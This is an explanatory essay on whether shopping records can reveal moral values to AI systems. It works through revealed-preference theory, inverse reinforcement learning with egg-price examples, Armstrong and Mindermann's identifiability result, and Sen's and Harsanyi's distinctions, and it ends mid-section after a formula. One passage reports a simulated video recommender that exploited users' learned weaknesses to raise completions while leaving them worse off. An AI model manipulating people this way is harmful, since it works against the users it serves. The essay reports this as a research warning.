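# Consumer choices as evidence of moral values in AI training

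## The argument from purchases to moral values

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems often want them to act in line with human values. One common way to find out what people value is to look at what they do, and much recorded behaviour consists of buying and using products. It is not obvious that an AI can learn anything about a person's morals from those records.

Suppose a shopper says that farmers should not keep hens in cages, but every week she buys the cheaper of two cartons of eggs, which comes from caged hens. An AI with only her receipts would most simply conclude that she prefers the cheaper eggs. If the cage-free carton costs two dollars more, the AI could also infer that better lives for the hens are worth less than two dollars to her. It could not infer that they are worth nothing to her, because her receipts would be the same whether she would pay an extra dollar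 or nothing extra. An AI that used the receipts to fill her next order would send caged eggs in either case. The receipts don't show her opinion of cages, which she may even have voted to ban.

A consumer choice is a purchase, a refusal to purchase, or the continued use of a product or service. A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from what a person chose when other options were available. A stated preference is a ranking that an observer infers from what the person says, usually in a survey. The distinction is a little unclear because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out, one can treat a survey answer either as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind or simply as more behaviour. A moral value is something a person holds to be right or good and uses as a standard for judging conduct, including their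 own.

The shopper can judge her own egg purchases wrong by her own values. Moral values also differ from preferences in form. A preference always compares one thing with another, whereas "caging hens is wrong" does not rank hens against dollars or anything else. Prices don't measure this kind of value either. The DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), distinguishes moral value from the value of goods in a market, and notes that markets miss or distort the value of many things, including friendship and justice.

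### Why developers turn to behaviour

Behaviour is plentiful, and shops already record it when they take payment. For a survey, someone has to write the questions, pay for the work and persuade people to answer. A purchase also costs the buyer money, so paying two dollars a week for the sake of hens is harder to fake than telling a pollster that they matter. Some AI researchers distrust stated preferences for this reason. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, a 2022 paper, calls them inadequate for explaining behaviour, since people often do not say what they really want.

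The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives behaviour a still larger role in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where one of his three design principles is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. The machine starts uncertain about what people want and revises its estimate as it observes them. This is a form of reward learning, in which an AI uses human choices or judgements to estimate a numerical score for outcomes and then tries to raise that score.

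Retailers already use shopping records, though for more modest aims. Amazon's shopping assistant, renamed from Rufus to Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, keeps a memory for each account that draws on the customer's shopping activity. Amazon reported that the assistant had more than 250 million users in one year as Rufus. The company said that customers' "conversations, browsing, and purchases on Amazon make Alexa more helpful" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2026). In one of Amazon's examples, a customer has told the assistant that she prefers organic produce, so it puts organic tomatoes first when she looks for pasta ingredients. If she had said nothing and bought ordinary tomatoes for years, the assistant would have had only her purchases as evidence, and she would be in the same position as the egg shopper.

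In *Behavior2Value*, Hou, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Peking University and the Chinese retail company Alibaba tried to infer values from shopping more directly. They collected 5,440 purchase episodes from Alibaba's marketplace Taobao. Each episode consists of a completed order and the customer's actions in the same product category over the preceding day, such as searching, reading reviews or checking coupons. Episodes contain 341 actions on average. The researchers took this approach partly because questionnaires are costly and do not suit behavioural data on that scale. They then trained a language model to name the "consumer values" behind each episode.

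Hou and colleagues use the word "values" in two senses. They introduce human values as stable beliefs about desirable goals and principles, which is close to the moral sense, but the labels they discuss, such as price sensitivity, brand trust and convenience, describe what a person looks for in a product. Their model picked the main label correctly in about 65% of test episodes, where "correctly" means in agreement with three psychology experts who had annotated the same episodes, and no shoppers confirmed the labels. They do, however, observe that an expensive purchase need not mean that the buyer is relaxed about prices, which matters a good deal for eggs, and they let the model answer that the evidence is insufficient. When they removed that option, the model's average score across the labels fell from 0.615 to 0.563, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

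### The three premises

An AI that goes from receipts to morals relies on an argument, whether or not anyone has written it down. Here it is:

1. A choice shows what a person prefers among the options they had.
2. That preference shows how much their moral values weigh with them.
3. The weight shown is what an AI should learn and act on.

Few people would endorse the argument in exactly these words, but closely related views appear in AI research. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a "preferentist" approach that they consider dominant in the field. It assumes that preferences represent human values adequately, that human rationality amounts to satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that AI systems should therefore align with those preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*,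 tried to measure how common such thinking is by reading 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% neither defined nor described values. The preferences in this literature typically come from human or automated raters who pick the better of two AI answers, so the figures provide little evidence about the use of sales data. But they do suggest that researchers often take the step in premise 2 without noticing it.

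Premise 1 requires more assumptions than it appears to. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) sets out what economists ordinarily assume when they infer a preference from a choice: the chooser correctly identifies the options, her choices fit a single consistent ranking, and that ranking is the same as the one in her head. In the paper's example of the first assumption failing, a person receives two candidates' files in a pile and takes candidate A's without looking inside, because the person likes to take the top file. An observer wrongly concludes that the person prefers A. Similarly, if a shopper takes whichever carton of eggs is at eye level, the purchase is little evidence of any preference about how hens are treated.

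The inference can fail even when a person's choices are consistent. Rubinstein and Salant also imagine someone who always chooses what makes her most unhappy. An observer could infer a consistent ranking from her choices, but it would list the options in reverse order of how happy they make her. To rule out such cases, the observer has to assume something about how people's choices relate to their aims, and cannot derive that assumption from the choices themselves.

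A receipt also shows what the shopper bought but not what other options they had. Logs like Taobao's are better in this respect because they include products that the customer looked at but didn't buy.

Premise 1 is true by definition if preference is defined in terms of choice, with no reference to mental states, as the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. On that definition, a shopper who buys the caged eggs over the others prefers them. But the preference is then only a description of what she did at the shelf, so the whole inference from her purchase to her morals depends on premise 2. An argument that uses this thin definition in the first premise and a richer one in the second equivocates on "preference".

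Premise 2 is true only if the ranking of the two cartons isolates hen welfare from everything else that differed between them, and if the shopper trades hen welfare against money on a common scale, so that "how much it weighs" has an answer. Neither condition is guaranteed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept because it records that one option ranks above another but not why. Someone could rank the cartons as our shopper does because they think hens feel nothing, are short of money this month, or suspect that the cage-free label is a marketing trick. Some people may also have no settled rate of exchange between a moral concern and a grocery bill, in which case the purchase creates an answer that did not exist beforehand.

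Preferences in the ordinary sense are not all selfish. People's views about justice and their concern for others influence what they choose, so their purchases can reflect their moral values. Premise 2 is the further claim that an observer can infer the strength of those values from the purchases.

The other two premises are about what people are like, while premise 3 is about what an AI ought to do, so no amount of purchase data could establish it. It holds only if an AI acting for a shopper, or for others, should give a value the same weight she gives it while shopping. That is fairly plausible for the weekly grocery order, where an assistant that overruled her usual choices and bought more expensive eggs would be spending her money on a cause she has so far chosen not to fund. It is much less plausible if the same AI is advising a legislature on hen housing, because the shopper might well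 say that her purchases were a lapse, or that they were never an answer to the policy question.

Gabriel's paper distinguishes six things an AI might align with: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their objective interests, and moral values, meaning what the AI ought to do, as defined by the individual or society. The argument from purchases tries to infer moral values from revealed preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which uses the same list, reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not sufficient for the purpose.

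### How much one purchase can show

A purchase can still be evidence of what a person values even if premises 1 and 2 both fail in some cases. There is a standard way to quantify how strong that evidence is.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way. Multiplying the prior odds of the hypothesis by the ratio gives the updated odds.

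In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 200 shoppers care about hens and 100 do not. Of those who care, 25% buy cage-free eggs. 5% of the others also buy them, perhaps because they like the taste.

| | Buy cage-free eggs | Buy the cheap eggs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 who care about hens | 25 | 75 |
| 100 who do not | 5 | 95 |

Buying cage-free eggs has a likelihood ratio of 0.25/0.05, so it favours caring by 5 to 1. Buying the cheap eggs has a ratio of 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79 to 1, so it counts only slightly against caring. An observer who starts at even odds should be 83% confident that the shopper cares after seeing a receipt for cage-free eggs, and 44% confident after seeing one for the cheap eggs.

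Buying the more expensive eggs is much stronger evidence of a person's values than buying the cheap ones, because most people in both groups in the table buy the cheap eggs. An AI that took every cheap carton as a sign of indifference would be wrong about 75 of the 170 people who bought one. Most of the purchases it saw would also be weak evidence, since few people buy the more expensive eggs.

Repeated purchases could make up for this if each were an independent decision. With these numbers, seven cheap cartons would then slightly more than cancel one cage-free carton. But weekly grocery purchases are rarely independent. If a shopper decided once and has bought the same eggs ever since, a year of receipts may contain little more evidence than the first one.

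This asymmetry depends on the situation and can reverse. If the shop has sold out of cage-free eggs and everyone takes the caged ones, the ratio is 1 and the purchase is no evidence either way. Now suppose the two cartons cost the same, and 90% of those who care and 50% of those who do not take the cage-free eggs (invented numbers again). Buying cage-free then favours caring by only 1.8 to 1, while buying caged counts against it by 5 to 1. Apart from the price, the receipt for caged eggs is the same in each case. To weigh the purchase as evidence, an observer has to know how often people who care buy caged eggs when they face that shelf at those prices, and how often everyone else does.

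## How economists and AI systems infer preferences from choices

To find out how often people who care about hens buy caged eggs, an observer needs a model of how people choose. Economists have built such models since the 1930s, and AI researchers have borrowed heavily from them. Nearly all these models rely on premise 1, that a choice shows what a person prefers among the options they had.

### Samuelson's consistency test

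Economists in the 1930s explained demand by supposing that shoppers rank bundles of goods by utility, a number for how well each bundle satisfies them, but nobody could measure utility. Samuelson complained in 1938 that even the most modern work showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he set out to explain demand without it.

*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) describes Samuelson's test, the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys bundle x when she could have afforded bundle y, she should not buy y on another occasion when she could have afforded x.

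Suppose Ann and Beth each spend $20 a month on eggs and buy some of each kind. In January a carton of caged eggs costs $2 and a cage-free carton costs $4. In February a shortage pushes caged eggs up to $4, and a special offer brings cage-free eggs down to $2. (The prices are invented.)

| | January purchase | February purchase | February purchase at January prices | January purchase at February prices |
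|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 caged, 4 cage-free | 1 caged, 8 cage-free | $34 | $16 |
| Beth | 2 caged, 4 cage-free | 4 caged, 2 cage-free | $16 | $16 |

Ann's choices are consistent. In February she could have bought her January bundle again and kept $4, but she bought a different one, so she prefers the February bundle. She didn't buy that bundle in January because it would have cost $34. Beth's choices are inconsistent. Each month she turned down the other month's bundle even though it was cheaper than the one she bought, so no fixed ranking that places more eggs above fewer can explain both purchases.

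Beth may still have had good reasons. Perhaps she baked for a school fair in February, or read something about hens that changed her mind. The test assumes that a shopper's ranking stays the same between purchases, and receipts can't confirm that.

With more than two purchases, an inconsistency can run in a loop, with x chosen over y, y over z, and z over x. The economist Hendrik Houthakker extended Samuelson's axiom to loops in 1950, but both men assumed that the observer knew what the shopper would buy at every possible price. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved a result for a finite list of purchases, which Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) set out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function can explain the whole list if and only if the list contains no loop in which at least one rejected bundle was strictly cheaper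 than the bundle bought. Economists call this condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. "Strictly increasing" means that more is always better, and "concave" means, roughly, that each extra carton adds no more utility than the one before.

Afriat's theorem also comes with a recipe for building the function. The observer looks for a utility number u for each purchase, and a positive number λ for the value of an extra dollar at the time, such that for every pair of purchases s and t:

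u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at the prices of t − amount spent at t)

For Ann, we can set January's utility to 0 and both values of λ to 1. The inequalities then require February's utility to be at most 34 − 20 = 14 and at least 20 − 16 = 4, so any number from 4 to 14 works. For Beth, they require each month's utility to be lower than the other's, which is impossible.

So a great many utility functions can represent Ann's purchases. Her purchase records show only cartons and prices, so they would be the same whether she hates cages or just likes the taste of cage-free eggs.

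The theorem also assumes that people would rather have more than less. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a constant utility function, under which the shopper is indifferent between all bundles, fits any list of purchases. That function fits Beth's purchases too, so she fails the test only because of this assumption.

### An experiment on giving

The same test works for anything that has a price, including generosity. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and another, anonymous student. A token could be worth more to the giver or to the recipient, so giving the other student a dollar cost between 25 cents and four dollars. Most students made eight choices, and a final group of 34 made eleven. The experimenters then picked one choice at random and paid it out in real money.

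Eighteen students violated at least one of the axioms, but most of the violations were tiny. If we allow errors worth up to 5% of the budget, only three students fail. To check whether the test was easy to pass, Andreoni and Miller also simulated people who choose at random. About 78% of them violated the axioms over eight choices and 95% over eleven, so chance does not explain the students' consistency.

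Consistency in giving also compares well with consistency in ordinary shopping. Andreoni and Miller cite an experiment by Aurelio Mattei with eight goods and twenty budgets, in which between 30% and 50% of subjects violated GARP. That test was harder, since 99% of random choosers would have failed it, but there is no sign that people are more erratic when they give than when they shop. In *Giving according to GARP*, a review of Andreoni and Miller's experiment, Eckel (2021) describes gifts as responding to price and endowment much as purchases do.

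What did the students want? Forty of them kept everything. Twenty-five always gave both people exactly equal payoffs, and eleven gave the tokens to whoever would get more money from them. The other students came close to one of these patterns without matching it. Here is how the three types would divide 40 tokens at two different prices:

| | Token worth 1 point if kept, 3 if passed | Token worth 3 points if kept, 1 if passed |
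|---|---|---|
| Wants the most for themselves | Keeps 40 | Keeps 40 |
| Wants equal payoffs | Keeps 30, passes 10 | Keeps 10, passes 30 |
| Wants the largest total | Passes 40 | Keeps 40 |

At the prices on the right, a utilitarian, who wants the largest total payoff, makes the same choice as an egoist, so an observer who saw only that choice could not tell them apart. Andreoni and Miller could distinguish them because they chose the prices in their experiment for that purpose. Shops don't set their prices to reveal this difference.

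This is the best case for inferring moral motives from choices. The students knew all their options, had to look at them to fill in the form, and were deciding only how much each person got. Premise 1 holds up well under those conditions, and the preferences it yields are clearly not all selfish.

Even so, the motive is partly a guess. A student may split the money equally because she thinks it fair, or because she would be embarrassed if the experimenter saw her keep it all. When giving a dollar cost a dollar, Andreoni and Miller's students gave away about 23% of the money. In two other studies they mention, people gave 9% and 15% on average under a double-blind procedure, which hides each person's choice from the experimenter too, so some of the students' generosity may have been for show. Andreoni and Miller conclude that people probably care about many things besides the final division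 of the money.

They also found that the assumption that more is better can fail. The final group made some extra choices in which they could only keep a fixed division of money or shrink both shares in proportion. In one, the other student would get thirteen times as much as they did. Eight of the 34 gave up some of their own money at least once, mostly when they would get less than the other student.

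### Choices that depend on menus and beliefs

Outside the laboratory, premise 1 faces two well-known objections. The first comes from Amartya Sen, who also argued that people sometimes act from commitment rather than preference. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen imagines a dinner guest who is offered the last apple in a basket. She would like it, but taking the last one would be rude, so she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. This reversal violates the weak axiom, because she could choose either an apple or nothing in both cases. Her reasoning is sound, but her manners make her look inconsistent, and an observer who discarded her choices as noise would lose the best evidence of those manners.

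We could repair the example by describing the first option as "taking the last apple". Then the guest is consistent again, because she never faced the same option twice. But the observer can only do this if they know that she cares whether an apple is the last one. If we may redescribe options however we like, everyone passes the test, since even Beth could say that January eggs and February eggs are different goods.

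The philosopher Daniel Hausman and others object that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful would wrongly expect her to do it again. Similarly, a shopper who cares about hens may buy caged eggs because she thinks "farm fresh" means cage-free, and her receipt would be the same as that of a shopper who doesn't care.

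Several philosophers have recently defended the definition of preferences as patterns in choice against such objections. Beck, who criticizes all three, describes their main replies as follows.

Christopher Clarke treats "preference" in economics as a technical term. Someone prefers falafel to kebab if she would choose falafel in certain circumstances, and a defender of this definition can count her beliefs among those circumstances. Sam's spoonful doesn't show a preference for wasabi, because she chose it in circumstances that included a false belief. Clarke also argues that everyday notions such as desire are too vague for economists' purposes.

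Johanna Thoma gives a more detailed account of beliefs. On her view, economists should describe options as the chooser believes them to be, and include a feature whenever believing it was present rather than absent would change the choice. Economists then need to know something about people's beliefs, but nothing about their motives. Thoma also doubts that economic preferences are mental states. For example, someone might drink coffee on most days because she likes the taste, but tea before an important meeting because she wants to stay calm. Economists would say she prefers coffee-without-a-meeting to tea-without-a-meeting, but she has probably never formed any such attitude.

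Kate Vredenburgh responds to another objection, that if a preference is just a pattern of choice, "she chose the falafel because she preferred it" seems to mean only that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh uses a theory on which one thing causes another if an outside intervention on the first would change the second. She argues that, on this theory, claims about preferences can still explain choices, for instance by describing how a change in someone's circumstances would change what they choose.

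Beck disagrees with both Thoma and Vredenburgh. He replies to Thoma that the features of an option that affect someone's choice are exactly the ones her motives respond to, so economists who look for those features are studying her motives under another name. Against Vredenburgh, he considers an intervention on a choice alone. If someone pushed your hand towards the tea without changing anything in your head, you would still choose coffee next time. Whatever produces both choices connects them, and Beck thinks we should call it the preference. He also sees no reason why a preference must be a conscious attitude. It could be any mechanism that weighs options, including one that switches to tea before meetings.

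He borrows another example from Francesco Guala, in which neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to contribute and is sorry that the fair won't happen, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. They behave identically, but Tony's regret is evidence that he would pay if his neighbours did. If preferences are only patterns in choice, it is hard to see why regret should count as evidence.

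I think we can leave the metaphysics open here, because neither side's view is much help to an AI with a pile of receipts.

If the defenders are right, only premise 2 concerns motives. If Beck is right, the AI needs to know what the shopper believed, and receipts don't record that. Beck would keep the economists' methods for inferring preferences if they also drew on other evidence.

### From behaviour to reward

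AI researchers face the same problem in a form of reward learning called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and the system searches for behaviour that earns a high score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. A shopping assistant might go through a year of orders and look for the weights on price, taste and hen welfare that make those orders reasonable. It could then use those weights to choose among different products in a new shop, where copying past orders would not work.

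Early methods looked for the reward on which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Real people make mistakes, so most researchers now allow for some randomness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify the most common way to do so as the Boltzmann model, named after a distribution in physics:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, and E[U(c)] is the utility they expect from it. The number β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. Researchers use the same model for stated preferences, including raters' comparisons of AI answers.

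Here is how it would work for eggs, again with invented numbers. Cage-free eggs cost $1 more a dozen, and 20% of shoppers buy them. Suppose that shoppers value the two cartons equally apart from the price and the treatment of the hens, and let w be the dollar value they place on the better treatment. If we measure utility in dollars, β is the price coefficient, which describes how strongly sales respond to price. Let it be 2 per dollar. The model then implies:

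ln(0.20 / 0.80) = 2 × (w − 1)

The left side is about −1.39, so w is about $0.31. An AI that fitted this model would conclude that shoppers value cage-free conditions at 31 cents a dozen.

If only half the shoppers noticed the cage-free eggs, and all the buyers were among them, then 40% of the people who made a choice bought cage-free. The left side becomes ln(0.40 / 0.60), or about −0.41, and the moral weight w comes out at about $0.80. That is more than two and a half times the earlier figure, even though the sales are the same.

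Other assumptions matter just as much. If the price coefficient were 1 rather than 2, the original calculation would give −$0.39, as if shoppers would pay to keep hens in cages. The model also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that adding a third option never changes the odds between the first two. Suppose the shop splits its caged eggs into two identical brands and each takes 40% of sales. Cage-free eggs still have their 20%, but their odds against either caged brand are now 1 to 2 instead of 1 to 4, and the estimate of w becomes $0.65, even though nobody's view of hens has changed. The same assumption rules out the behavior of Sen's dinner guest, because it implies that a second apple should not affect her choice between the first apple and nothing.

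| Assumption about the same 20% of sales | Inferred value of cage-free, per dozen |
|---|---|
| Everyone noticed, price coefficient of 2 | $0.31 |
| Half noticed, and all the buyers were among them | $0.80 |
| Everyone noticed, price coefficient of 1 | −$0.39 |
| Everyone noticed, two identical caged brands counted separately | $0.65 |

Charging the same price for both kinds of eggs for a week could help distinguish between the two models. At equal prices, the $0.31 model predicts that 65% of shoppers would buy cage-free. The $0.80 model predicts about 42%, as long as the new price didn't make more people look.

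But it would not show why half the shoppers never buy cage-free eggs. They may not notice them, or they may notice them and reject them at every price the shop has tried. Sales at those prices would be the same either way, but we would know that these shoppers don't want cage-free eggs only if they had noticed them. Otherwise, we would know nothing about what they think of cages.

### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from errors

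This problem is quite general. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, which represents what they want, and a planner, which turns what they want into behaviour. The planner includes the person's skill, biases and carelessness. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

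Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what a person would do in every situation. Even then, the observer can't work out the person's reward function, because for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This is easy to prove, since one such planner produces the behaviour regardless of the reward.

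For a shopper who always buys caged eggs, the possibilities include these:

| What she wants | How she turns it into purchases |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | Buys caged eggs whatever she wants |
| Exactly what she buys | Always picks what she wants most |
| The opposite of what she buys | Always picks what she wants least |
| Better lives for hens, and to save money | Fairly sensible, but hurried and easily misled by labels |
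| Worse lives for hens, and to waste money | The reverse of the planner in the row above |

Most of these explanations seem silly, but an observer cannot rule them out by preferring the simplest one, which is the approach the paper's title refers to. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. The first three rows are about as short as any explanation can be, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. The last row is almost exactly as short as the one above it, since a programmer can get from one to the other by putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward.

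The realistic explanation of a shopper's choices is probably the longest, because it has to describe the particular ways people go wrong. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of how a shopper turns her preferences into purchases would need to include details like that. A preference for simpler explanations therefore favours wrong ones, including the explanation that she wants exactly what she buys.

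Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claim about the silly explanations for any reasonable choice of programming language, but they only conjecture that the realistic explanation is more complicated. The conjecture seems likely to be right. In support of it, they point out that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and that nobody has found a simple recipe for separating preferences from mistakes despite a very long search.

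No amount of watching will reveal which of someone's choices were mistakes, which also makes the result different from the ordinary ambiguities in this field. An observer can't tell whether every reward has been doubled, but this is harmless because the ranking of options stays the same. An observer that hasn't seen how a rational person responds to some price can learn this when the price changes.

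An appendix to the paper gives an example from poker. Alice holds a strong hand against Bob and calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and have concluded that her hand is probably better. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he will. Her goals in the two cases are opposites. We could learn more by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but we would still rely on assumptions about what sensible behaviour looks like.

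### What later methods assume

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences from choices. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are plausible and what counts as acting reasonably. Every method of inferring preferences from choices has to make some assumptions of this kind.

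One approach is to list the known biases and account for them. Owain Evans and colleagues had already done this for a few biases, such as the tendency to give too much weight to the near future, by inferring people's biases and preferences together. This approach can fail if the list omits an important bias, a possibility that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise. In the egg example, an AI that models impatience but not inattention will still arrive at $0.31.

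Another approach is to learn the biases from data, as Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019. In the early version of such work that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, the system starts with a planner that is rational apart from random noise and adjusts it to fit a person who makes systematic errors. It avoids the absurd explanations because it assumes that people are nearly rational. A system could also learn how people plan from tasks where their goals are already known, but then someone has to supply the goals and assume that people plan the same way elsewhere. That might be reasonable for solving a maze, but it is less obviously reasonable for shopping in a supermarket.

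Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume that people are resource-rational, meaning they make good use of limited time and attention. On this view, a shopper who grabs the usual carton isn't making an error, because comparing labels every week would take more effort than it is worth to her. This one assumption explains a lot of behaviour that would otherwise require a list of separate biases. But it leaves open whether she would want an AI, which can compare labels with almost no effort, to keep buying the same eggs.

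Some normative assumptions are explicitly moral. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* gives the example that moral values matter more than preferences based on taste. An AI that adopted this rule would treat our shopper's purchases quite differently from one that didn't, and the purchases themselves couldn't show whether it should adopt the rule. The paper predicts that a complete list of such assumptions would be far too long to write by hand, and suggests that programmers will have to try some, see what the AI does, and revise them.

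It also warns that a system that has learned people's errors can exploit those errors. In its simulation of a video service, a system that had information on both its users' preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of the videos it picked, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. When a system always picked the video the user would like best, users finished only about 46%. So a model of human error accurate enough to recover people's values can also be used to sell them things they don't want.

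In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue for relying much less on observed behaviour. They point out that many statistical biases do not shrink as the sample grows. One is omitted variable bias, which arises when the data leave out something that influenced the outcome, such as whether a shopper noticed the cage-free eggs. If half the shoppers never saw the eggs, going from a thousand receipts to a billion would bring the simple model's estimate closer to $0.31, but that figure would still be wrong. Rodemann and colleagues would rather have developers state the principles an AI should follow, because they think people are better at writing down sound principles than at living by them. That avoids inferring values from behaviour, but someone then has to choose the principles.

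Some of the information missing from the receipts is factual. A shop could find out how many shoppers noticed the cage-free eggs by asking them on their way to the till. Deciding what the AI should conclude about those who didn't notice is harder. One shopper might be grateful to have the eggs pointed out, while another might have stopped reading labels because she would rather not know. Whether failing to notice was a mistake depends on what each shopper cares about, which is what the AI was trying to find out.

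## Why a preference is not yet a moral commitment

Suppose an AI has solved all of these problems. It knows which eggs the shopper noticed, what she believed about them and which of her choices were slips, and it has correctly inferred that she prefers the eggs from caged hens at today's prices. Under Premise 2, the AI would then infer from that preference how much weight she gives her moral values. This inference can still fail, because people can have the same preference for very different reasons, only some of which are moral.

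### Sympathy and commitment

Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) starts from what the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth called the first principle of economics, that everyone acts only from self-interest. Edgeworth didn't believe this of people in general, but he thought it was close enough to true in war and trade. Sen points out that the principle becomes true by definition if economists define both preference and utility in terms of choice. Anyone who chooses consistently then appears to maximize her own utility, whether she is "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist".

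Sen distinguishes narrow self-interest from two other motives, sympathy and commitment. If hearing about other people being tortured makes you ill, your concern is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel any worse, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. Sen regards acting from sympathy as egoistic in an important sense, because the sympathetic person feels better when others do.

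Two shoppers with identical receipts might have paid two dollars more for cage-free eggs for different reasons. One is upset by the thought of cages, so paying more gives her some peace of mind. The other feels nothing much about hens but thinks caging them is wrong. In Sen's strict sense, commitment means choosing something you expect to be worse for you than another option you had. The second shopper's choice fits this definition because she expects to be worse off than if she had bought the cheaper eggs.

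Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second immediately takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which one he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. This would be a good reply if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoyed seeing his friend happy. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment, and that doing so would have been a sacrifice. Like Tony's regret about the Christmas fair, his anger provides evidence that his choice alone would not.

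Commitment can also coincide with self-interest. Someone may refuse caged eggs out of duty, but if buying them would also have made her feel guilty, refusing is best for her anyway. Sen's wider sense of commitment covers such cases if she would have made the same choice in at least one situation where it was no longer best for her. He admits that this is hard to establish, even about oneself. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, goes further and argues that people can follow rules beyond their own goals, even when those goals include the good of others. For example, someone who has no objection to meat might keep it out of a shared kitchen because her flatmates object to it, and her grocery receipts would then look like a vegetarian's.

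In the 1977 essay, Sen thought commitment played little part in most purchases of consumer goods, and he gave boycotts of South African avocados and Spanish holidays as rather exotic exceptions. He expected it to matter more at work and in decisions about public goods, which everyone who cares about them can enjoy, whoever pays. Shops now stock many more products with ethical labels, so shoppers have more opportunities to act on their principles. But if Sen was even roughly right, purchases are among the choices in which people show the least commitment, so they give an AI little evidence of it to learn from.

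### Ranking the rankings

Sen objects that economists use a single preference ranking to describe a person's interests, what she thinks she should do, and what she actually does. Someone who saw no difference between these would be the "rational fool" of his title.

He proposes that we also rank the rankings. Imagine a shopper who can buy caged eggs, cage-free eggs or no eggs, and who could order these options in four ways:

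| Ranking | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she thinks is most moral | No eggs | Cage-free | Caged |
| What she does | Cage-free | No eggs | Caged |
| What is best for her, counting her pity for hens | Cage-free | Caged | No eggs |
| What is best for her, leaving out the pity | Caged | Cage-free | No eggs |

The rows are ordered from most to least moral in her judgment. She thinks her conduct falls short of the ideal but is better than doing whatever suits her, and she couldn't express that opinion with a single row. Sen insists only that people can usually say more than which ranking is best, not that they can put every possible ranking in order.

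Purchases reveal at most the second row. In an ordinary week the shopper buys cage-free eggs, which also come first in the third row. If the shop sells out of them, she goes without eggs, whereas someone who followed the third row would buy caged ones. But an observer who saw her go without could conclude that caged eggs now disgust her so much that she is happier with none. Further purchases would reveal more of the second row, but not how it relates to the others. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen as saying that evidence of commitment must also come from other sources, "including introspection and discussion".

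A ranking of rankings can also affect what people do. The same essay discusses someone who prefers lamb but wishes she preferred the vegetarian dish, and who may order it for that reason. An AI that saw the order would probably infer, wrongly, that she likes the vegetarian dish more than lamb.

### Harsanyi's two preferences and Sagoff's two roles

Before Sen, the economist John Harsanyi proposed giving each person two preference rankings. He called them subjective and ethical preferences in 1955, and personal and moral preferences in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (Harsanyi, 1977). Personal preferences guide everyday behaviour and favour oneself, one's family and one's friends over strangers, though they are rarely completely selfish. Moral preferences are those a person would have if she chose between social arrangements with an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position.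 A millionaire who favours capitalism because it made him rich is expressing a personal preference. If he would still favour it without knowing whether he would be rich or poor, his preference is a moral one.

Harsanyi argues that a rational person in that position would choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. If V₁ to Vₙ are the utilities of the n members of society, she would maximize:

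(V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ) / n

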